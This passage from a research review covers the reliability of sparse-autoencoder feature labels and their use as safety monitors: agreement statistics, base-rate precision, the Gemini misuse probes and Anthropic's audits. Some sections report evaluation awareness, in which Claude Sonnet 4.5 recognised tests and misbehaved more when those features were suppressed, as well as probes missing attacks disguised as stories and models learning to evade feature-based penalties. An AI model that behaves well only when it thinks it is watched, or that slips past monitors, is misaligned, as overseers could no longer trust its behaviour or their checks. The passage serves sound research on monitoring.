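|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model and the psychologists agreed on 103 + 402 features, so

$$p_o = \frac{505}{723} = 0.698$$

$$p_e = \frac{286}{723} \cdot \frac{138}{723} + \frac{437}{723} \cdot \frac{585}{723} = 0.565$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.698 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} = 0.31$$

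Raw agreement was 70 per cent, but chance alone would have produced about 56 per cent. The paper reports that the model kept 75 per cent of the features the psychologists kept. It does not mention that the psychologists kept only 36 per cent of the features the model kept. The model kept too many features, although it was prompted to reject a feature when unsure.

Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. As a first filter, it would reduce the psychologists' work by 60 per cent but discard a quarter of the good features. Zhang and colleagues chose a similar arrangement, in which a psychologist checked the model's judgments. If the model replaced them, most of the features it selected would be wrong by the psychologists' standards.

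The question was clear enough for the psychologists to answer fairly consistently. Before their discussion, their average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. But they judged only the effects of steering. One candidate feature fired on 88 per cent of sentences about conscientious behaviour and 10 per cent of sentences about its opposite, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. Rejecting such a feature as a way to control conscientiousness is not evidence that "conscientiousness" wrongly describes when it fires.

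### Intruder detection

People can also look for a feature's pattern without seeing a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted a test for this from research on topic models. The judge sees five short passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four passages and some random tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick out the intruder, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

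The human judges were the paper's authors, and the 56 features came from a very small model, SmolLM2 135M. Human accuracy averaged 65 per cent, or 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. Accuracy was above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. The judges could therefore see a pattern in most of these features, but often not a clear one.

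Two people judged the same smaller set of 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.77 to 0.93). Each feature had only three to five prompts, so one answer could move its score by 20 points or more. With that much noise, such a high correlation would be surprising if the two people had seen different prompts, so they probably saw the same ones. If so, the correlation shows that they reacted alike to particular sets of passages, which is weaker evidence that they would agree about the features on new ones.

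Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on these 40 features had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. On the full set of 56 features, the correlation between human and model scores depended on the model:

| Model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

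All the models except the smallest correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, more strongly than they did with people. The models may share tendencies that people don't have. But the human scores came from 10 to 20 prompts per feature, compared with 100 for the models, and the extra noise alone would lower the correlation between models and people. People also tended to score features higher than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests Claude wasn't using convoluted patterns that people can't see.

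Human intruder scores correlated less strongly with the scores of written labels, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. People can recognise a feature's pattern even when its label describes it badly, so a low detection score doesn't show that the feature is uninterpretable.

### Matching answers and different scores

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the scorer in *C2R*, a paper on reducing feature splitting and absorption. The model matched people's judgments 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation between the scores derived from the two sets of judgments was only 0.74.

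Three people from a university, with high-school-level English, each acted as both explainer and scorer for 30 features. For every feature, each person read passages that activated it, wrote a label, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. About 12 of each person's 450 predictions differed from GPT-5-mini's.

The correlation compares whole features, and each feature's score depends on just 15 answers. The average automatic score in the paper's main comparison was about 0.92, or roughly 14 right out of 15. If most features score 13, 14 or 15, one different answer can move a feature past many others. The correlations for the three people were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86, and with 30 features that spread could easily be due to chance.

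The large share of inactive passages doesn't explain the high match rate, either. The paper reports no kappa, but even if both judges had said yes to only one passage in ten, a match rate of 97.3 per cent would give a kappa of 0.85. GPT-5-mini therefore seems a good substitute for these people for single judgments, but a less reliable one for ranking features. Rankings already change when researchers draw new passages, and changing the judge adds more variation.

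The passages also seem to have been easy to judge. In the paper's example, the label describes words for round or circular shapes, and most of the test passages either contain such a word or have nothing to do with shapes. A label like "deception" would produce many more borderline cases, and this study does not show how well people and models would agree on those.

### Rating a finished explanation

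*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people accept the same explanation of a feature. Its system describes what activates the feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated the explanations of 40 features in Gemma 2 2B. Neither saw the other's ratings or the system's scores. On a five-point scale for the plausibility of the proposed relation, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and a weighted kappa of 0.841. (Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements.) For 37 of the 40 features, they agreed on whether the explanation deserved at least 4 points, with an ordinary kappa of 0.826. The system's scores, which came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had rank correlations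 of 0.809 and 0.777 with the two researchers' ratings.

The sample deliberately included explanations with low, middle and high system scores. Judges agree more easily on an order when the items differ a lot, so these correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen features. When GPT-5.6 Sol rescored explanations from the full set of 250 features, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.649 with DeepSeek's.

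The two researchers agreed less about what kind of relation a feature had. They classified each relation as "equivalent" (the input and output descriptions express the same concept), "shift" (the concepts differ but are linked) or "break" (no link is apparent). They chose the same category for 70 per cent of features, with a kappa of 0.576. Qwen and the psychologists had almost the same raw agreement but a much lower kappa. The researchers' kappa was higher because they used all three categories fairly often, so chance would produce only about 29 per cent agreement.

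This disagreement affects one of the paper's main findings, that the input and output meanings of 70.7 per cent of 215 features are not equivalent. A model helped sort the features, and the authors reviewed the results. If two experts differ on three features in ten, other judges might get a noticeably different percentage.

| Study | Task | Human judges | Features | Between people | People and model |
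|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Judge steering effects | 3 psychologists | 723 | κ = 0.74 | κ = 0.31 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Find the intruder | 2 people | 40 | r = 0.87 | r = 0.86, 0.69 |
| Jin and colleagues | Predict activation | 3 people from a university | 30 | Not given | 97.3% match, r = 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Rate plausibility | 2 SAE researchers | 40 | ρ = 0.865 | ρ = 0.809, 0.777 |

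The last two columns mix different measures, so the rows don't form a ranking. Agreement seems to be better when the question is concrete. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains how some models route tokens to specialised subnetworks. In a small test, its model scorer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The scorer only had to decide whether highlighted tokens fitted a description. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of just 0.48 between people and models on whether a plan for validating an explanation was sound, and drops that question from its official measures.

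### Crowdsourced ratings beyond the top activations

Human studies often show people only the inputs that activate a feature most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to avoid this, using paid online workers and neurons from image-recognition models. If workers see only a neuron's top images and say that the label fits, their ratings show that the neuron's strong activations are mostly true instances of the label. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall, swapping recall and precision as Huang and colleagues did, but for someone using the neuron as a detector, it is precision at high activation. The ratings don't show whether the label fits weak activations, or how many images fit the label without activating the neuron.

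Their alternative is the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a whole collection of $N$ images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

$\bar{a}_i$ is the activation on image $i$, and $\bar{c}_i$ records whether the concept is present. Both are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Activations take little compute, but having three workers check every image for the concept would cost about $600 for a single label. A small random sample would be cheaper, but might include no images with the concept.

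They therefore use importance sampling, which draws the most informative images more often. SigLIP, a model that needs little compute, estimates whether each image contains the concept, and the chance of drawing the image is roughly proportional to the size of $\bar{a}_i$ times the rescaled estimate. They then give each rating a smaller weight the more likely its image was to be drawn, so that the oversampling does not bias the result.

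This also helps to find misses. If one image in 100 contains the concept, $\bar{c}_i$ is about 9.95 for those images and about −0.10 for the others. So among images with the same low activation, one that SigLIP classifies as containing the concept is about 99 times as likely to be sampled as one that it classifies as not containing it. Importance sampling matched the accuracy of random sampling with about one-thirtieth as many images.

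The workers also made mistakes, on about 13 per cent of their answers. When a concept is rare, mistaken yeses can outnumber correct ones. Oikarinen and colleagues combine the answers by Bayes' rule. If $m$ workers judge an image and $s$ of them say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

$$P = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{s}\,\eta^{m-s}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{s}\,\eta^{m-s} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{s}(1-\eta)^{m-s}}$$

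where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability before anyone has answered. With $\eta$ at 0.13 and $\pi$ at 1 per cent, one yes raises the probability to 6 per cent, two to 31 per cent and three to 75 per cent. Two people can therefore agree that a rare concept is present and still more likely than not be wrong. If SigLIP had put the starting probability at 50 per cent, two yeses would raise it to 98 per cent. Using SigLIP's guesses in this way reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

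Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 neuron-label pairs from $108,000 to $720. Each pair needed 90 images and two workers per image. The savings estimates come from simulations and a pilot with five neurons that had clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the savings may be smaller for vaguer concepts.

In the full study, the best labelling method had an average correlation of only 0.19. Two methods that use large language models averaged about 0.12, although they can produce much more detailed labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods use only the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific.

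Adapting the method to SAE features in language models would require a lightweight classifier for each concept. If the concept were lying, a lie that the classifier missed would seldom enter the sample, and if it did, its large weight would make the estimate unstable. Using the classifier's guesses as starting probabilities also means that they partly determine the result. For one of the two image models, using them this way raised the best method's average correlation from 0.15 to 0.24.

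### Plausible labels and faithful labels

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what happens in the model. Agreement between people is evidence of plausibility. Liu and colleagues describe their human study as a test of plausibility, and most of the other human studies should be read the same way.

Judges can agree on a plausible but wrong label when they have all seen the same selected examples. Suppose a feature fires only on fiction about liars, and its ten top-activating passages are all about con artists. Twenty readers might well accept the label "deception", but the twentieth adds almost no evidence because all of them have read the same ten passages. A model scorer that closely imitates people will accept the label too, so high agreement between people and models may just mean that they make the same mistake.

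The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also look different from the rest. In a variant of the intruder test, all five passages activated the feature, but four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Judges who see only the strongest passages may therefore agree on a pattern that the weaker ones don't share.

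Judges could agree on either of two labels for the "conscientiousness" feature that Zhang and colleagues chose as their main example. On conscientious sentences that activated it, a full stop was almost always among the three most active tokens, so people looking at the highlighted tokens would probably agree on "full stops". But in a set of 500 paraphrased sentence pairs, the feature fired on 349 of the conscientious sentences and only 20 of the others, which presumably ended in full stops too. People reading whole sentences would probably agree on "conscientiousness". They might be right, or they might be responding to the more positive tone of those sentences. Testing the feature on sentences that describe careless behaviour in a cheerful tone could settle whether it responds to conscientiousness or tone, which adding more judges could not.

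Agreement shows that people can apply a label consistently. Error rates depend on that consistency, as the two conflicting definitions of deception showed. If readers agree closely on new texts chosen without regard to the feature's activations, their judgments can serve as the standard for counting the feature's misses and false alarms. A model that agrees with them on the same kind of text can do most of the counting.

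## What a monitor needs from a feature

Careful readers can count a feature's hits, misses and false alarms, but how good those counts must be for a monitor depends on how rare the concept is. A false-alarm rate that does little harm in a test set where half the texts are deceptive can make a monitor useless if only one in ten thousand real texts is deceptive.

### Precision at low base rates

Suppose a monitor processes $N$ texts, and a share $b$ of them contain the concept. With recall $r$, the feature fires on $rbN$ of those. With false-alarm rate $f$, it also fires on $f(1-b)N$ of the others. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels out:

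$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The table applies this to a million texts, of which 100 contain the concept.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

The feature in the last row has an excellent balanced accuracy of 0.95, but a reviewer would have to read about 530 of its alerts to find one real case.

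When a concept is rare, the ratio of true to false alerts is roughly $rb/f$. For at least half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate. Better recall hardly helps. In the first row, raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent increases precision only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent.

### How many texts a test needs

To show that a false-alarm rate is very low, a test needs many texts without the concept. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent texts is $(1-f)^n$. A tester who sees none can rule out rates of $f$ or higher with 95 per cent confidence once this chance is down to 5 per cent:

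$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

For a rate of 0.01 per cent, $n$ is about 30,000. If one false alarm turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 texts to support the same bound.

The same reasoning applies to recall. A feature with 95 per cent recall has a $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 per cent, chance of firing on all of 59 true cases. So 59 hits out of 59 support the claim that recall is above 95 per cent. If the feature misses one case, the tester needs 93 cases to support the same claim. A feature with 96 per cent recall has only a 9 per cent chance of passing the 59-case test, and even one with 99 per cent recall would fail it nearly half the time.

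The false-alarm test is often easier than the test for missed cases, even though it uses many more texts. The tester can run the feature on 30,000 random texts from the stream and read only those that set it off. Missed cases don't set it off, so the tester has to find them another way. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a tester would have to read about 590,000 random texts to find 59 true cases. Searching the feature's alerts would be quicker but would find only cases the feature catches. Testers therefore usually write true cases or collect them elsewhere, and these may differ from the ones in the stream.

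### Test texts and real texts

The formulas assume that the test texts are a random sample of the texts that the monitor will process. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that a detector can perform badly when this assumption is false. Their probes use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones too, including harmful requests inserted into large amounts of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

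| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe using highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

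The first probe averages its score over all tokens, so a request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 9,000. The third uses the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, so a longer prompt offers more chances for a stray high score. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off a detector, the detector would go off on 0.1 per cent of 1,000-token texts and 59 per cent of 900,000-token texts. A monitor that uses an SAE feature's highest activation in a transcript has the same problem, so its false-alarm rate needs testing on transcripts of realistic length.

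The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It works on long prompts even though its training data included none. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3 per cent of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

Length is only one of the relevant differences. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts but on 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous data breach happened. A service for security professionals would therefore have far more false alarms than a general one. The probe also missed 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story.

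When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses. Whether this is too lenient towards misses depends on the base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the weighting would suit someone who thought a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that base rate, given the selected probe's error rates on short prompts, only about 1.3 per cent of its alerts would be real attacks, so they would need a second check.

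### Single features, groups of features and probes

An engineer who wants to detect a known concept can use a feature with a suitable label, train a classifier on a group of features, or train a probe on the activations. An SAE feature usually fires when the activation is far enough along one direction, which a linear probe could also learn to detect. With plenty of labelled examples, a probe should therefore do about as well as a feature, or better, on text like its training text. Researchers hoped features would do better on new kinds of text, where a probe might fail because it had learned accidental cues from its training text.

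In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with a linear probe at recognising requests with harmful intent, including some that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The test data came from different collections and used different jailbreaks from the training data. On the test data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.999. The best single features did much worse, and could not fully separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training data. Groups of about 20 features could separate the training data, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the test data. Training the SAE further on chat text closed about half the gap.

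Even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't show that a probe is good enough for a rare concept. The new data had 3,850 examples, some of them harmful. If all of them had been harmless and the probe had raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.08 per cent, eight times the base rate in the table above.

The probe also benefited from the SAE. While examining the SAE's features, the team noticed that only the harmless training examples included questions, and they removed such cues before the comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to treat question marks as a sign that a text was harmless.

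Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. They trained classifiers on groups of 16 or 128 features and compared them with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They also tried conditions that might favour features, such as few training examples, unequal classes and wrong labels. On average, adding the feature classifiers to the available methods did not help in any of these conditions.

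Feature classifiers that read only the last token beat the standard methods 2.2 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 19.6 per cent when the classifiers could use a feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the competing probes still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let those probes use the whole text too, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern in which early gains for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

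A monitor depends on its feature's error rates, and two of the single features show why choosing by label is risky. One, labeled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an engineer searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

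Features also had one advantage over probes. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature matched the majority vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. The SAE was trained without the labels, so the feature was less likely to reproduce their errors.

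Researchers disagree about whether such comparisons count against SAEs in general. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind post that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a research tool, but someone choosing a detector for a known concept still has a good reason to prefer the probe. Korznikov and colleagues also found low recovery rates on artificial activations, which suggests that the dictionary may not have a suitable feature.

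Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, makes a similar distinction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda considers SAEs good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a concept that someone already has in mind. An auditor might also use an SAE and then a probe, first noticing a behaviour because an unexpected feature fired, then collecting examples of it to train the probe.

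### Detectors in use

Features have nevertheless reached at least one commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to the AI agents of the Japanese company Rakuten. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main one, and a classifier uses many of the small model's SAE features to decide whether each token is personal data. The classifier learns what each feature's activity predicts, so the features don't need labels.

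The developers trained the detector on invented messages for privacy reasons, then tested it on real ones. It had better recall on the real messages than any probe on raw activations, contrary to the DeepMind result. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including the size of the shift from invented to real messages, the large amount of Japanese text and the smaller dictionary. In another experiment, on text like the training data, the advantage over ordinary probes disappeared when the text was all English.

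The detector had an F1 score of 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the developers asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It cost between 10 and 500 times less than larger language models with similar accuracy. However, a smaller language model that the developers had trained for the task found exactly the right words as often as the SAE detector did, and was better at finding at least half of each item. These are the vendor's own results, and personal data is a concept with much clearer boundaries than deception.

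Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini to detect misuse. They also recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies prompts that score near either end of its range and passes the uncertain ones in between to the language model. When the probe passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

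A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose a feature produces 90 true and 1,000 false alerts, and a language model then accepts 95 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 86 true and 50 false alerts remain, so precision rises from 8 to 63 per cent. This assumes that the model is no more likely to be wrong about texts that falsely triggered the feature than about other texts. If both misclassify fiction about liars as lying, precision will improve less. The second check can't recover the 10 cases that the feature missed.

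### Internal readings in audits before release

An audit has different requirements from a monitor because investigators choose which transcripts to examine and can follow up each reading with an experiment. A false lead therefore wastes some of their time. According to a June 2026 update from Anthropic, its researchers typically start from transcripts of worrying behaviour, identify important features active in them, and sometimes use those features as probes on other transcripts.

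The update also describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, which leave investigators with far fewer features to read. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles. A judge model rated the turn-averaged features the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were less useful for picking out one turn from ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for ordinary features, because ordinary features often reflect specific words.

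Anthropic used features in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, to study evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises a test and may behave better because of it. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article in Transformer, reports that features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a set of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

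"Fake or suspicious content" could simply describe the emails, which were fake, so the activations alone don't show that these features affected the model's behaviour. Suppressing them changed that behaviour, which suggests that the model's good conduct depended partly on what the features carry, provided that suppressing unrelated features equally strongly does not have the same effect. In Nanda's account, a very simple method was enough. Anthropic subtracted the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user.

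### Natural language autoencoders

Since then, Anthropic has developed a method that produces sentences instead of a list of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error small:

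$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. A description is therefore good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. The objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries of text, then penalised it during the main training for drifting too far from its starting point.

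The descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about specific details, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those appearing once. These checks cover only statements about the text, because a statement about what the model was considering can't be checked by comparing it with the text.

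Anthropic's researchers therefore treat the descriptions as leads and look for other evidence before relying on them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, sometimes before anything in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, the model reported its own answer of 491 to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer. An analysis based on SAE features supported this account.

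To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader model check whether the description of any token showed that the model suspected a test. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 per cent on a standard coding benchmark. The rate was under 1 per cent on real conversations from users who had consented to the use of their data.

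The grader agreed with people on 97 per cent of individual descriptions. If the other 3 per cent were all false alarms scattered at random, 78 per cent of transcripts would have at least one among their 50 descriptions. The low rate on real conversations is an important control because it shows that false alarms are much rarer than that.

To check the measure further, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues strengthened or weakened the model's internal signs of being in a test, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same. The measure therefore seems to rise and fall with the model's suspicion, but a rate of 26 per cent doesn't mean the model was suspicious on exactly 26 per cent of problems. On the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the awareness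 the model expressed openly, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

In a direct test of auditing, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, agents with these descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. SAE features helped reveal individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

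The method takes too much compute for a monitor that has to read everything, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of output. The verbalizer also writes a new description every time, so testers have to measure the errors of a whole procedure, including the choice of tokens and the grader, rather than count how often a fixed label's feature is right.

### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

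In these audits, interventions helped to establish what a reading meant. One can argue that a monitor doesn't need them:

1. A monitor's job is to separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't.
2. Recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate determine how well it does this.
3. People can estimate all three by counting, without changing anything inside the model.
4. The estimates will hold in use if the test texts resemble the texts in use.
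5. So a feature with good enough error rates is good enough for a monitor, whether or not the model computes with it.

Probes are a good example of this. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind post reported earlier experiments in which linear probes classified text very well but mostly relied on accidental correlations, and interventions along their directions did not work. The same person thought such probes could still be good for identifying deception, where the goal is prediction. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. The argument above is consistent with that caution, since its only conclusion is that the information is good enough for sorting texts.

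"Reliable correlation" must mean reliable at the real base rate. Suppose half of the test texts contain the concept, and the detector's yes-or-no answers have a correlation of 0.98 with the truth. If misses and false alarms are equally common, the detector misses 1 per cent of the texts that contain the concept and flags 1 per cent of those that don't. If the concept appeared in only one text out of 10,000, about 1 per cent of the flagged texts would contain it.

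The main reply concerns the fourth premise, because the model and its inputs change. The Gemini probes show what can happen when prompts get longer or attackers disguise their requests. Changes in the model can matter as much. The features for suspicious content grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training, so a threshold set on an early version would probably have produced more alerts on the final one for the same texts. Using a monitor in training is riskier still, because if developers penalise a model whenever a feature fires, it may learn to do the same thing without activating the feature.

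People who make this reply often want causal evidence instead. They reason that if a model can't deceive without a certain feature, the feature will fire on new kinds of deception too. This would be a strong guarantee against misses, but it requires the feature to be necessary for deception, which intervention tests seldom show. Causal evidence can stop holding for the same reasons a correlation can, as Munigety found when the sentence structure changed. It also puts no bound on false alarms, since a feature that a model needs for lying might be just as active when the model writes fiction.

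Causal evidence could still be a reason to expect a correlation to last longer. If two features have the same error rates but only one affects whether the model lies, that one seems safer to use on a new version of the model. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it.

Marks raises a harder problem about the third premise. Sometimes no available data can separate the concept from a close rival. For example, one model may give the answer it believes, while another gives the answer its human user believes. If people label the examples, the two models will look the same when the labels are right, and the second will score better when the labels are wrong. Counting errors against those labels can't reveal the problem, but knowing how the model produces its answers might. Another participant doubted that this would happen often if researchers put as much effort into creating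 data as into interpretability. Experimenters can, for instance, ask questions to which they know the answer and the simulated user does not. This works for facts that somebody can check, but not when a model has information that nobody else has.

When people can label a concept, regularly measuring the correlation between the feature and the concept is the better protection against that correlation breaking down. Every month, an engineer could insert 59 newly written deceptive replies into the monitored stream and read every alert raised by 30,000 ordinary replies. A new version of the model would need the same test before anyone relied on the old threshold, even if the causal evidence from the previous version was strong.

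## Existing schemes for grading evidence

An engineer who has test results for a feature must still decide what those results justify claiming or doing. Doctors and geneticists face similar decisions, and they have rules that assign mixed evidence to one of a few levels and limit what people may claim or do at each level. Interpretability has one elaborate scheme like this, which was designed for a different kind of claim than a feature label, and some much simpler practices.

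### Certainty about medical treatments

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a scheme for rating how confident researchers can be in an estimate of, say, a drug's effect on the risk of stroke. Its four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. A high rating means the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate, and a low rating means it may be substantially different.

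The starting level depends on the type of study. As *Evaluating phone call follow-ups in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review that uses the method, explains, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then look for five problems:

- risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in the studies' methods;
- inconsistency, meaning unexplained differences between studies;
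- indirectness, meaning that the studies answered a somewhat different question;
- imprecision, usually because there were too few patients;
- publication bias, meaning that unwelcome results may never have appeared.

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, and the deductions add up. *Quadriceps, hamstring and patella tendon autografts for primary anterior cruciate ligament reconstruction*, a review of knee surgery, gives the example of trial evidence that drops from high to low because it has two serious problems. Reviewers can also raise the rating of good observational studies, but *Obstetric, foetal and neonatal outcomes in adolescent pregnancy in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that they rarely do.

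The GRADE level then determines the wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk, "probably" reduces it or "may" reduce it, and at the lowest level its effects are "very uncertain". Readers who have never heard of GRADE can still tell how sure the researchers are. Feature labels could easily use similar phrases. At present, the label "deception" looks the same on a web page whether a model generated it from forty passages or someone tested it for a month.

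Most of the five problems have counterparts in tests of labels. A test on short web snippets is indirect evidence about long chat transcripts, a test on 20 texts is imprecise, and scores that change with the sample of passages are inconsistent. Showing only the clearest features in a paper is similar to publication bias.

### Genetic variants and permitted actions

Classifying genetic variants is more like labelling features, because there are so many variants. According to *Congenital hearing loss*, each person's genome differs from the reference genome in 3 to 4 million places, and only a few of these variants cause a disease by themselves. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) sets out the joint standard of two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology and the American College of Medical Genetics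 and Genomics. It has five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. In a survey cited by *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, 62 of 65 laboratories used these classes.

Richards and colleagues define "likely" as more than 90 per cent certain. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary and that most variants lack the data for a numerical estimate.

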